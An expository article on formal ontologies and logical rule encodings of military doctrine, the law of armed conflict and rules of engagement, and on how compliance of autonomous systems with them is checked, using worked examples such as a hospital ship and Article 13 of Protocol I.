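# Ontologies of military doctrine and ethical rules for autonomous systems, and how compliance is checked

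## Doctrine, rules of engagement and ontologies: the background

Armed forces govern the use of force through doctrine, law, rules of engagement and orders, all written for people. An ontology of military doctrine restates part of that material as a formal vocabulary, which defines the kinds of things in the domain and the relations between them so that software can reason over them. Researchers have built such ontologies, along with sets of logical rules, so that data keeps the same meaning when the information systems of different services exchange it. They also want to hold autonomous systems, meaning vehicles and weapons that choose some of their own actions, to the limits that bind a human crew. Checking whether a machine keeps to those limits requires knowing where each limit comes from and whether anything can override it.

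### Law, doctrine, rules of engagement and orders

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the international law on conduct in war. According to the UK government's *The UK and international humanitarian law*, its two main sources are treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and custom, the general practice that states accept as law. Four principles govern hostilities. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified drafting guide by officers from four navies and armies, words them roughly as follows.

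- Military necessity: a force may take the measures it needs to complete an operation successfully, provided the law does not forbid them.
- Humanity: a force may not inflict suffering, injury or destruction beyond what a legitimate military purpose actually requires.
- Distinction: a force must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and direct its operations only against combatants and military objectives.
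- Proportionality: a force may not launch an attack if the incidental harm to civilians and their property that it expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.

The US Department of Defense concedes in its *Law of War Manual* that principles are less specific than rules, and that interpretations of how they apply to a given situation may therefore vary. The *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) reprints the passage.

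Doctrine is a force's authoritative written guidance on how it organises, plans and fights, but it is less binding than "authoritative" suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5120.02C* (2012) described US joint doctrine, which covers all the services, as "authoritative, fundamental principles requiring judgment in application". Since January 2019 it has been "official advice", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. *Joint Doctrine Ontology* (Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues, 2015) explains that joint doctrine normally prevails where a single service's doctrine conflicts with it, and stresses that doctrine supplies a common lexicon. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary*, no doctrinal term may conflict with law, regulation or policy.

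Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority stating when, where and how troops may use force in an operation, though Cole and colleagues note that in some countries they are only guidance. The mission itself comes from an operations order, which often includes the rules as an annex. In the United States, the starting point is the Standing Rules of Engagement, whose current version dates from June 2005, according to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020). Theatre commands then tailor these rules, as many as nine subordinate levels amplify them, and soldiers receive a pocket card of "shall", "shall not" and "may", according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*. Commanders at each level may tighten the rules they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them.

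The law forbids excessive incidental harm to civilians. A government may set a lower limit for its own forces through the rules of engagement, and a commander may lower it again for one town. An operations order can assign only targets that fall within the resulting limit. An order that breaks the law is invalid, since the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 381*, a short guide for all personnel, forbids them to give or carry out illegal orders. Doctrine is separate from these limits. It shapes how a staff plans the attack, and a commander may depart from it for good reason but may not depart from the law. An encoding that lists doctrine, law and rules of engagement together without distinguishing them loses this difference.

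The policy part of the rules also changes. In March 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained to reporters of "stupid rules of engagement"; Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) replied that such rules must always comply with the law. An encoding therefore needs a fixed legal part and a policy part that changes with governments and operations. Armed forces generally classify the rules for actual operations, so public research must rely largely on published law, training material and invented scenarios.

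### An ontology in miniature

*Best Practices of Ontology Development* (Rudnicki, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes an ontology as a graph whose nodes stand for types of thing and whose edges stand for relations between types. The graph's main structure is a hierarchy of "is a" links between specific types and more general ones. The types are usually called classes, and the particular things that belong to them are called individuals.

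A naval example needs five classes (Vessel, HospitalShip, ProtectedObject, MilitaryObjective, StrikeMission), one relation (hasTarget, from a mission to the thing it is to strike) and four axioms:

- HospitalShip ⊑ Vessel: every hospital ship is a vessel.
- HospitalShip ⊑ ProtectedObject: every hospital ship is a protected object.
- ProtectedObject ⊓ MilitaryObjective ⊑ ⊥: nothing is both a protected object and a military objective.
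- StrikeMission ⊑ ∀hasTarget.MilitaryObjective: whatever a strike mission has as its target is a military objective.

The individuals are a ship, Alba, and a strike mission, M1. One officer records that Alba is a hospital ship. Another, working from an old list, records Alba as M1's target. A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from an ontology and detects contradictions in it. Here it derives that Alba is a military objective, because M1 targets her, and a protected object, because she is a hospital ship. Nothing can be both, so the reasoner reports an inconsistency, even though no one wrote a rule specifically about Alba.

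The formulas belong to description logic, a family of logics, mostly decidable fragments of first-order logic, for defining classes and relations. A logic is decidable if some procedure answers every question of the relevant kind correctly in finite time. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the standard language for ontologies and is based on description logic. Decidability limits what OWL can express. OWL can easily require every target to be a military objective, but it has no natural way to state that expected harm is excessive in relation to an anticipated advantage. Rudnicki and colleagues recommend OWL because it is the standard and has the best tools, though they say it is not ideal. A rival, Common Logic, can express more but lacks some of OWL's computational features. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) made a similar choice for robot missions in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy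 Using An Ontological Framework*. They began with Prolog, a logic programming language, but abandoned it because it was potentially undecidable.

Reasoners are much worse at detecting missing information, because OWL follows the open-world assumption, which treats a statement not known to be true as unknown, not false. Suppose that a second strike mission, M2, targets a vessel called Borea, and the file contains nothing else about Borea. The planner meant the fourth axiom as a test of the target's status, but the reasoner uses it to infer that Borea is a military objective, even though nobody has established this. Similarly, if an axiom requires every strike mission to have a commander's approval and M2's approval is blank, the reasoner infers that an unnamed commander approved it.

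Brutzman and colleagues had this problem with their own ontology, where restrictions meant to bound the world sometimes added new entities to it. They also had trouble because two names in OWL can refer to the same thing. If a mission can have at most one commander and the file lists two names, the reasoner infers that both names belong to one person, unless someone has stated that they belong to different people.

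A database normally follows a closed-world convention, treating whatever it does not contain as false, so a query for strike missions without approval returns M2. SHACL, a language from the web standards body W3C, similarly tests whether the recorded data meet stated conditions. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring it in 2022. The closed-world convention suits the signature on an order, where a blank should mean unsigned. An unidentified radar contact should stay "unknown", because a system that treats "not known to be civilian" as "not civilian" is dangerous.

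### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Classes and relations describe what exists. Directing conduct requires deontic rules, which state that an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Textbook systems start from obligation, O, and use it to define the other two. An act is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, F(a) = O(not a), and permitted if it is not forbidden, P(a) = not F(a). In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues point to deontic logic as one way to formalise the specific prohibitions, permissions and obligations that express the law's principles.

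The textbook definition of permission, under which any act the rules do not mention is permitted, fits rules of engagement badly. Cole and colleagues adopt the opposite convention in their handbook. If the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond individual and unit self-defence. They make an exception for freedoms of navigation, such as a ship's right of innocent passage through another state's waters, which need no specific rule unless an authority wants to restrict them. Anyone encoding the rules therefore has to decide for each clause whether an act it does not mention is permitted.

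Much of the law consists of defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. The small ontology above leaves out one such exception. Under the Second Geneva Convention, a hospital ship can lose its protection if it commits acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties and ignores due warning. In description logic, new facts never cancel old consequences, so learning that Alba had done this would not remove the conclusion that it is protected. The modeller must either write the exception into the axiom beforehand or use a logic built for defaults. Defaults can also settle cases of doubt. In its 2023 update of the *Law of War Manual*, the Department of Defense told commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. Under that presumption, Borea is protected until someone learns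 otherwise, which is the reverse of what the OWL reasoner derived.

Lawyers have to settle which rules override which before programmers can encode them. Military necessity, for example, overrides a prohibition only where the rule itself provides for it, as the ban on destroying enemy property does when the necessities of war imperatively demand the destruction. From the late nineteenth century until the end of the Second World War, Germany argued that necessity could override specific rules more generally, but war crimes tribunals rejected the argument. According to the manual, this is because states had already weighed military needs when they made the rules.

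### Four questions inside "does the system comply?"

Work on machine-readable rules has several starting points. In 1996, researchers associated with the Naval Postgraduate School in California published a robot control architecture modelled on a ship's crew. Battle Management Language, an attempt to express a commander's intent unambiguously for computers, dates from around 2000. Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems* described the ethical governor, software that tests a proposed use of force against encoded rules and then permits or blocks it. The Joint Doctrine Ontology, which restates the US military dictionary, followed in 2015. The Naval Postgraduate School's Mission Execution Ontology, an OWL model of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, appeared in 2017. In January 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for ways to measure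 whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult missions.

All these researchers write about compliance, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Let R(s, a) mean that the law and the orders allow action a in situation s. The programmers have an encoded version of the rule, R\*, and the machine has its own picture of the situation, s\*. Four conditions are then in play:

1. Consistency of the orders: the mission orders are complete and free of contradiction, so every situation the mission can meet leaves at least one allowed action.
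2. Faithfulness of the encoding: the formal rule means what the legal or doctrinal text means, so R\*(s, a) holds exactly when R(s, a) does.
3. Conformance of the software: the program never acts against the formal rule, given its inputs, so it takes action a only if R\*(s\*, a) holds.
4. Correctness of perception: the facts fed to the rule are true, so s\* agrees with s on everything the rule mentions.

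Conformance establishes R\*(s\*, a). If perception is correct, R\*(s, a) follows, and if the encoding is also faithful, so does R(s, a), which is compliance in the ordinary sense. The derivation requires all three conditions. Consistency is not part of this derivation, but without it the machine may reach a point where every available action breaks an order.

The orders for M1 are inconsistent if one paragraph requires a radio report every hour and another imposes radio silence. Better programming cannot fix this, because even a machine that followed its orders as closely as possible would have to break one of the two.

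It is harder to see when an encoding is unfaithful to its source. Cole and colleagues warn that "proportionality" has two meanings. In self-defence it limits force to what the threat requires, while in the conduct of hostilities it weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Arkin and colleagues, in their brief list of principles, define proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective needs, which is close to the self-defence sense. Software built on that definition alone would compare the force with the objective and ignore harm to civilians. Carswell, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, finds that treaty and customary law is hard to turn into coherent rules of engagement even for human readers, so an encoder often starts from a text that has already lost some of the law's meaning.

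A program can break a rule because it checks compliance at the wrong time. For example, it might check a ship's status when an operator assigns the ship as a target, but not check again before firing. If a message reclassifying the ship as protected arrives in between, the program acts on an outdated result, even though the rule is sound and the facts in memory are correct.

Haze may hide the red crosses on Alba's hull, and an image classifier may label the ship a troop transport. The machine then attacks a hospital ship even though every rule works as intended. Brutzman and colleagues openly set this perception problem aside by assuming a robot that can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to breach a constraint.

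The kinds of study in this field divide the four questions among them, and each takes something for granted.

| Kind of study | Question it mainly bears on | What it usually takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual models | Consistency of the terms in which staffs write orders; faithfulness to doctrine | That the source texts are sound |
| Formalised rules | Faithfulness | True facts about targets and civilians |
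| Automated checks of orders | Consistency | That each constraint means what its label suggests, and that the vehicle can recognise a breach |
| Proofs about software | Conformance | A faithful rule and true inputs |
| Simulations and sea trials | Conformance in the cases run; at sea, some perception | That those cases resemble operations |
| Experiments with language models | Faithfulness when a model reads rules; conformance when it applies them | That the sample of cases and the marking are fair |
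| Human review | Faithfulness, and whether the other evidence suffices | The reviewers' own reading of the law |

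## Conceptual models of doctrine and ethics

A commander can compare two staffs' orders only if both staffs use their words in the same sense. The designers of Battle Management Language promised to guarantee this for computers with an unambiguous representation of doctrine, but Morosoff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had produced one by 2015. The Joint Doctrine Ontology has the smaller aim of restating the vocabulary of doctrine, and does not cover the commander's intent. It restates the vocabulary because officers can usually work out an ambiguous term from its context, while software and developers without military experience often cannot.

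### Turning a dictionary into an ontology

Morosoff and colleagues based their ontology on the US military's dictionary, then numbered Joint Publication 1-02. In June 2015 the dictionary held some 2,803 terms from 81 doctrinal publications. They chose it because US forces already have to use its terms, whereas most existing data standards were developed ad hoc to meet local needs. They planned the ontology as a "shadow" of the dictionary that would change whenever the dictionary did.

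The dictionary's editors follow a guide that forbids circular definitions, among other things, but the dictionary still contains errors. For instance, it defines a "contingency operation" as one that the Secretary of Defense designates as a contingency operation, or that becomes one by law. So Morosoff and colleagues add their own rules. Each general term may have at most one parent term, and its definition must name the parent and state the feature that sets the term apart from everything else under that parent. Definitions therefore take the form "an A is a B which Cs".

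"Operational area" needed this treatment. The dictionary gave two narrower terms as examples, "joint operations area" and "area of responsibility", and called "operational area" itself an "overarching term" for the places where forces conduct operations. That defines a word, and troops cannot deploy to a word. Morosoff and colleagues replace it with "a geographic area in which military operations are conducted". The parent is "geographic area", and the distinguishing feature is that operations take place there. In description logic, with a relation name invented for illustration, this could become:

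OperationalArea ≡ GeographicArea ⊓ ∃siteOf.MilitaryOperation

The sign ≡ means that both sides have the same members, and ∃ means there is at least one such operation. The dictionary defines "theater of operations" as an operational area that a geographic combatant commander defines for the conduct or support of specific operations, so it falls under OperationalArea. Most of the dictionary's definitions also name a broader class and then narrow it, and these broader classes give the ontology its hierarchy.

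But the rewriting may change the meaning. The two examples in the old definition are areas that some authority has marked out, while the new definition covers any place where an operation happens. The formula also causes a problem for areas designated in advance. If a planner records a theatre of operations for a campaign that never begins, the reasoner still concludes that at least one operation takes place there, because the definition requires one. A modeller could avoid this by writing the OWL version differently.

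Morosoff and colleagues work through the joint publications from the general to the specific, for example from joint operations to space operations. For each publication, they collect the dictionary terms it defines and add any terms, such as "commander", that those definitions use but the dictionary does not define. They rewrite the definitions in regular English before translating them into OWL.

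Morosoff and colleagues expect doctrine writers to use the ontology to trace dependencies. Before changing the definition of "base defense", an editor could list every term whose definition relies on it, directly or through other terms. Each term could also have a web page with its revision history, so that a developer could check which version of a definition a specification refers to. On the project's page, they also suggest measuring adherence to doctrine, which might reveal where doctrine needs to change. This use comes closest to checking compliance, but they offer no method for computing such a measure.

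In 2015 the ontology was still being built, with examples online. The work plan began with five modules (tasks, functions and missions; planning; civil operations; space operations; air mobility) and left three more undecided. Morosoff and colleagues promised to test the ontology's usefulness at every stage, but the figures in their paper come from related Air Force projects. In one of these, a model of US Transportation Command's operations, combined with a tagging program, cut the number of people needed to monitor for critical information by 20% and the time needed to discover it by one to three days. This is some evidence that rewriting definitions in this way helps staffs find information, but it does not show whether people or machines then follow doctrine.

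### Basic Formal Ontology and the Common Core Ontologies

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) provides the top of the hierarchy, the most general terms, under which all the others fall. The philosopher Barry Smith leads its development at the University at Buffalo. Rudnicki and colleagues recommend it partly because it is small and neutral between subjects, with no classes for ships, people or weapons. It divides everything into continuants, which persist through time, and occurrents, which unfold in time. The classes below matter most for military use.

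| BFO class | What belongs to it | Naval example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A material thing that exists in its own right | The hospital ship Alba |
| Quality | A feature that a thing simply has | Alba's length |
| Function | What a thing's design equips it to do | A radar's function of detecting ships |
| Role | A status that a thing has through circumstances and can lose without physical change | Being the commander of a mission |
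| Generically dependent continuant | Something that can pass from one carrier to another and stay the same, above all information | The content of a strike order |
| Process | Something that happens over time | The strike |

Morosoff and colleagues argue that joint doctrine implicitly divides war into things, attributes and processes, and that Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) therefore suits it well.

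The small naval ontology in the previous section breaks the single-parent rule by placing HospitalShip under both Vessel and ProtectedObject. A modeller using BFO would keep Vessel as the parent and treat protection as a role that Alba has. This is better because Alba can then lose protection and remain a hospital ship, as the Second Geneva Convention allows. The ontology can record the date of the loss, but a lawyer has to judge whether the ship's conduct was bad enough to forfeit protection.

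The Common Core Ontologies (CCO) fill the gap between BFO's abstract classes and the vocabularies of particular specialisms. CUBRC, a research organisation in Buffalo, began them in 2010 with money from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and released them publicly in 2017. NCOR, the National Center for Ontological Research, counts eleven ontologies in the suite. Rudnicki and colleagues argue that a class at this middle level should apply to a large share of the things in its domain. An ontology of artefacts should therefore leave out calibre, which belongs in a more specialised ontology of weapons. It should also leave out mass, which applies to every material object. Jensen, De Colle and colleagues concede in *The Common Core Ontologies* that documentation of the suite's contents and design patterns has been "comparatively minimal", so two teams could easily use the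 same class in different ways.

### A plan and its execution

In BFO, a plan is information and its execution is a process. If a staff sends one strike order to three ships, there are three copies of the order but only one plan. If the staff then cancels the strike, the plan still exists even though it was never carried out.

The mission M1 in the earlier example blurs this distinction, since "M1" could name either the order or the attack. If the captain sees that Alba is a hospital ship and refuses to fire, a database that treats the order as the attack will still list Alba among the vessels attacked. Judging compliance requires separate records of the order and of what happened, so that what happened can be compared with what the order required and what the rules allowed.

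OWL makes the link between them awkward. Its relations hold between individuals, and a cancelled strike leaves no individual for the order to refer to. A modeller can invent a placeholder strike, but Rudnicki and colleagues insist that every assertion in an ontology must be true of the world, and there was no such strike. The alternative is to state that whatever the order prescribes is a strike on Borea, the unidentified vessel in the earlier example:

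Order2 : ∀prescribes.StrikeOnBorea

This is true both of a cancelled order and of an order that prescribes nothing, so a reasoner cannot distinguish the two from the formula alone.

### Adoption by US defence and intelligence agencies

In April 2023 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and the intelligence community's chief data officer signed terms of reference for a joint ontology working group. According to *The DoD/IC Ontology Working Group* (Limbaugh and Rohr, 2024), the group's job is to draw up "voluntary best practices" and conformance tests, and it makes recommendations without seeking to dictate compliance. In February 2024 the defence and intelligence data officers agreed to use Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) and the Common Core Ontologies (CCO) as the "baseline standards for formal DOD and IC ontology", according to *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists*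 (Gambini, 2024).

It is less clear how far this binds anyone. CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data* says that the two data councils "direct the use" of the baselines, and John Beverley, a Buffalo philosopher who co-directs NCOR with Smith, told Gambini that the agreement "directs agencies" to use open-source standards. NCOR's *Common Core Ontologies* uses the weaker word "endorsed". CUBRC and the university develop the two ontologies and have an interest in the stronger reading. Even on that reading, the quoted wording covers only formal ontologies, not most of the databases that the armed forces run.

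Work on common vocabularies has continued since then. In March 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office circulated a draft paper, *Moving to a Canonical Controlled Vocabulary Model* (2024). In July 2025 a senior Pentagon official announced a pilot of a new "data dictionary", according to CDO Magazine's *DoD to Pilot ‘Data Dictionary’ for Seamless Interoperability by Year-End* (2025). Congress then created a department-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

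BFO's maintainers have also been working to reconcile it with rival standards. *Comparing Information Exchange Standard and Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) presents first steps towards aligning BFO with a data standard of British origin. EIN Presswire's *Data Standards to be reconciled* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the leaders of BFO and NIEMOpen agreed to explore how a single exchange could conform to both. NIEMOpen is a framework that government agencies use to exchange data in 19 domains. US agencies were still reconciling several vocabularies two years after the baseline decision.

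### Where obligations belong

BFO has no class for obligations or rights, and ontologists who extend it disagree about where to put them. Their choice determines whether an obligation in the model can pass to someone else, lapse, or exist without a document.

CCO treats a regulation as a kind of directive information that prescribes an act as required, prohibited or permitted. A ban on attacking hospital ships therefore belongs to the same general category as a plan. This approach suits anyone who needs to trace a rule back to a paragraph and a version. But a duty and its text can each exist without the other. A crew that shreds every copy of an order is still bound by it, while a revoked order binds nobody even though it stays in the archive. Customary law binds states even where no single text contains it.

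An obligation can also be modelled as a role of the person who has it. This makes clear who must act, but in BFO a role belongs to one bearer and cannot move to another. When a captain hands over command, the modeller has to end one obligation and create a second, although the navy would regard it as the same duty passing to a new officer. Prohibitions are even harder to model, because a role in BFO is meant to be realized in some process, as a duty to report is realized in reporting, and it is difficult to say what process realizes a duty not to attack a hospital ship.

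The Document Acts Ontology, developed with documents such as medical consent forms in mind, combines the two ideas. It treats claims and obligations as generically dependent continuants that people create through declarations, for instance by signing something, and that then take the form of roles in particular people. The same obligation can therefore pass from one captain to the next. However, the standard example of a generically dependent continuant is information, and this approach requires the category to include things that are not about anything. Rights are a further difficulty because they come paired with duties. Alba's protection means that every opposing commander has a duty not to attack her, and a role that only Alba bears does not represent those commanders' duties.

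None of these choices makes a reasoner enforce the rule. If an ontology contains the prohibition as information and someone records that a warship has attacked Alba, the reasoner reports no inconsistency, because a rule and a breach of it can both exist in the real world. The small naval ontology produced a contradiction only because its axioms make an unlawful strike logically impossible. An investigator therefore could not record a real attack on Alba without making the whole ontology inconsistent.

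A modeller can avoid both outcomes by defining a class of breaches:

ProhibitedStrike ≡ Strike ⊓ ∃hasTarget.HospitalShip

The reasoner now classifies the attack as a ProhibitedStrike, and the data stay consistent. But the definition is wrong because it also includes a strike on a hospital ship that has lost its legal protection. Correcting it requires deciding what the law forbids, which neither BFO nor CCO specifies.

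### An ethical vocabulary for robots

IEEE 7007-2021, the Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems, addresses ethics directly. It covers robots in general and has no military focus. Below a top-level ontology, it has four modules, which cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy and protection, transparency and accountability, and the management of ethical violations. Each module combines terms and definitions with axioms in first-order logic, which can express more than OWL but is not decidable.

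The norms module lets designers describe a norm and relate it to the agents and situations it concerns. It does not specify which ethical theory to use or which norms a robot should obey. Because the standard has a separate module for violations, designers can also represent a breach and attribute it to someone, which was not possible with the small naval ontology.

A navy could use this vocabulary to record that a norm protects Alba, that a drone's plan conflicted with the norm, and that a particular officer was accountable. It would still have to write the norm, with its exceptions, and give the drone some way to recognise a hospital ship. The privacy module would be useful for a care robot but would add little here. The standard includes use cases that illustrate how designers can apply the terms, but a robot built around the vocabulary might behave no better than one built without it.

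### How ontologists test their models

The easiest test is to run a reasoner on the definitions, which Morosoff and colleagues want doctrine staff to do at every revision of the dictionary. The reasoner would catch a class that can have no members, for example if an editor made "captured hospital ship" both a protected object and a military objective. The ontology would remain consistent until somebody recorded an actual captured hospital ship, so a careful tester looks for such classes as well as for contradictions.

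Passing a consistency check shows only that an ontology's statements could all be true together. An ontology that defined a hospital ship as any vessel painted white would pass, but it would classify white yachts as hospital ships. A circular definition such as "a contingency operation is an operation designated as a contingency operation" also passes, because it contradicts nothing. To find circular definitions, an editor has to search for loops in a network of dependencies between terms, like the one Morosoff and colleagues drew for "base defense".

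Ontologists also write competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. Limbaugh and Rohr give an example that could serve as one. An analyst who runs a keyword search for "fighter jet" gets a report about a jet of water from a sewer and misses one about an F-22. With an ontology that lists the F-22 as a kind of fighter jet, a search engine finds the right report. Passing such a test shows that the ontology covers the questions its developers thought to ask. If one of those questions is "which strikes were prohibited?", the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the ontology defines a prohibited strike.

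Human reviewers must judge whether a definition matches what doctrine means. Some communities have made this review formal. NCOR's *Cyber Ontology Foundry*, a shared collection of cyber security ontologies, has reviewers check each submission's scope, documentation, logical quality and maintenance, among other things, and does not guarantee acceptance. Rudnicki and colleagues propose settling disagreements by looking at the world, which works well for aircraft but less well for doctrine, where the disputed fact is what an institution has laid down. An ontologist can see that the old entry for "operational area" defined a word rather than the thing it refers to, but only the doctrine staff can decide whether the term covers an undesignated street where a patrol is fighting. Morosoff and colleagues thank two officers from the Joint Staff directorate that oversees military terminology, but they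 report no formal approval of the rewritten definitions. Without that approval, the dictionary's own wording remains authoritative.

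## Turning legal and engagement rules into logical conditions

The class ProhibitedStrike wrongly covered hospital ships that had lost their protection. To correct it, someone has to write the conditions for losing protection into the logic. This leaves many decisions to the encoder, who turns the text into formulas, as a short treaty article on civilian hospitals and clinics shows.

### Article 13, from text to formula

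Under Article 12 of *Protocol I*, the first of the 1977 Additional Protocols, armed forces must respect and protect medical units and may not attack them. A civilian unit keeps this protection under Article 13 unless someone uses the unit to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian function. Even then, protection may cease only after an unheeded warning that sets, "whenever appropriate, a reasonable time-limit". The article excludes four things from harmful acts: staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients, guards at the unit, small arms taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, and soldiers there for medical reasons.

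An encoder might start with the bare prohibition, where u stands for any civilian medical unit:

MedicalUnit(u) → Forbidden(attack(u))

This protects a clinic even while a mortar crew fires from its yard. Adding the harmful act turns it into a prohibition with an exception:

MedicalUnit(u) ∧ ¬HarmfulUse(u) → Forbidden(attack(u))

Now protection vanishes with the first mortar round, because the formula has no warning in it. A warning brings in time. Let t be the present moment, w the moment of the warning and d the time it allows:

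MedicalUnit(u) ∧ ¬Lost(u, t) → Forbidden(attack(u), t)

Lost(u, t) ↔ HarmfulUse(u, t) ∧ ∃w ∃d (Warned(u, w, d) ∧ w + d ≤ t ∧ ¬Heeded(u, w, t))

If the crew opens fire at 10:00 and the opposing force issues a two-hour warning at 10:20, the formula forbids an attack until 12:20. The clinic keeps its protection if the crew leaves at noon, but loses it if the crew is still firing at 12:20.

The double arrow makes the formula more definite than the treaty. The treaty's phrases "not cease unless" and "only after" give conditions that must hold before protection can be lost, which in logic is an arrow from Lost to the conditions. The double arrow adds the converse, that protection is lost whenever the conditions hold. This is a natural reading of the treaty, but the encoder chose it. The encoder must also decide what the individual words mean.

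| Words in Article 13 | What the encoder decides |
|---|---|
| "medical units" | Whether a mortar in the yard affects the whole hospital or only the nearest building |
| "acts harmful to the enemy" | Which acts count, since the article lists only some that do not; a lookout on the roof with a telephone is a hard case |
| "used to commit" | How long a single act counts, for example whether firing last week still matters today |
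| "warning" | Who has to receive it, by what means, and whether a general warning issued before the act is enough |
| "whenever appropriate" | When a force may set no time limit at all |
| "reasonable time-limit" | The length of d |
| "unheeded" | Whether partial compliance is enough, and who has to establish that the harmful use has stopped |

The time limit d is the hardest of these to set in advance. An hour may be enough to move a tent with two patients, but not an intensive care ward. Troops who come under heavy fire from a hospital's windows can fire back without waiting. The encoder can enter a fixed number, write a formula that depends on the number of patients, or leave d for an officer to set. If an officer sets it, the software checks only that the deadline has passed, and the officer judges whether it was reasonable.

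The encoder must also decide what the program should conclude once the clinic loses protection. Under the textbook definition of permission, a program containing only these formulas would permit an attack on the clinic at 12:20. The law would not yet permit it, because the clinic must also have become a military objective, and the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the expected harm to patients. The law also does not oblige anyone to attack. The safe approach is for the program to conclude only that Article 13 no longer forbids the attack, and then check the other rules.

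These are legal decisions, but programmers may end up making them. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, warns that many people who work with the law's abstract principles lack legal expertise, and that difficulty in translating those principles into specifications can produce features that break the law. One remedy is to record each decision. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, use an ontology to link each manoeuvre of a driverless car to the legal source and assumptions behind it. Developers might assume, for instance, that an adult outside the marked crossing will wait for the car, but a child might not. In two example scenarios under German law, the researchers found that writing such assumptions down helped to reveal gaps in the specification. An encoding of Article 13 could similarly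 store "two hours" with the name of the lawyer who chose it and the reason. A reviewer could then challenge the figure much more easily than an unexplained constant in the code.

### Rules of engagement in OWL and SWRL

*Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules* (Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues, 2015) encodes the San Remo set of rules of engagement to help staffs choose between courses of action. The handbook by Cole and colleagues suits this kind of research. Its publisher, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) in Sanremo, offers it in the foreword as an aid to realistic exercises.

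Santos and colleagues describe the rules and a generic situation in an ontology, and use SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which adds if-then rules to OWL. An invented rule in this style might read:

Vessel(?v) ∧ hasIdentity(?v, Hostile) ∧ locatedIn(?v, OperationsArea) → mayEngage(?v, true)

The reasoner applies the rule to every vessel that meets all three conditions. SWRL keeps OWL's open-world assumption and has no built-in way for one rule to override another, so an exception has to be written as a positive condition in every rule it affects. For Article 13, a program could not infer from a missing record that a warning had gone unheeded. Somebody would have to record that it had, which is laborious but safe. If one rule concludes that a ship may engage a vessel and another that it may not, the reasoner can at best report a contradiction, which the staff has to resolve.

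Santos and colleagues evaluated their approach by encoding the San Remo rules, which tests whether the languages can express such rules. Testing whether the program gives good advice would require scenarios where experienced legal advisers had already agreed on the answer. Pai, Yang and Chung (2017) also combine ontologies with rules, expressing military doctrine as Horn clauses, in which a single conclusion follows from a list of conditions. The quality of their system's advice would also need testing.

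### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible logic lets an encoder state Article 13 much as a lawyer might explain it:

r1: MedicalUnit(u) ⇒ Forbidden(attack(u))

r2: Lost(u) ⇒ ¬Forbidden(attack(u))

r2 > r1

The double-shafted arrow means "normally implies", and the last line gives r2 priority. To add another exception, the encoder writes a new rule and a new priority without changing r1. If two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, standard defeasible logic draws neither conclusion. The machine then needs a default, such as holding fire.

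When rules conflict, lawyers apply general principles: higher law prevails over lower, specific over general, and later over earlier. Someone encoding the rules could store each rule's rank, scope and date and compute most priorities automatically. But the principles can themselves conflict, as when a later general treaty contradicts an earlier specific one, and a lawyer then has to decide which rule prevails.

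Answer set programming is another approach. The program computes "answer sets", which are consistent collections of conclusions that its rules support. Here ":-" means "if":

protected(U) :- medical_unit(U), not lost(U).

lost(U) :- harmful_use(U), deadline_passed(U), not heeded(U).

"Not" means that the program cannot derive the statement. In the first line, this keeps the clinic protected unless the program can show otherwise. In the second line, it can remove that protection by mistake. If the mortar crew leaves at noon but the drone's radio link is down, the program cannot derive that anyone heeded the warning, and at 12:20 the clinic loses its protection. The programmer can prevent this by replacing "not heeded(U)" with "still_harmful(U)", a fact that someone has to observe after the deadline. Both versions are plausible translations of "unheeded", and a programmer could easily choose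 the dangerous one without noticing.

An answer set program has no answer set if its rules imply that an attack is both forbidden and not forbidden, so the machine gets no instruction. Whoever encodes the rules can instead write the conflicting ones as alternatives. The program then returns an answer set for each way of resolving the conflict, and something else has to choose between them.

An encoding this small is easy to test exhaustively. The three conditions under which a medical unit loses protection have eight true-or-false combinations, and a lawyer can check the program's output for each. A rule set with 30 such conditions has more than a billion combinations, so lawyers can check only a sample. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that an early attempt to build an ethical governor in formal logic had trouble handling even simple contradictions, which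 made it hard to guarantee the system's behaviour. He adds that a designer has to decide in advance which rules to include, so the system may fail in situations the designer did not foresee.

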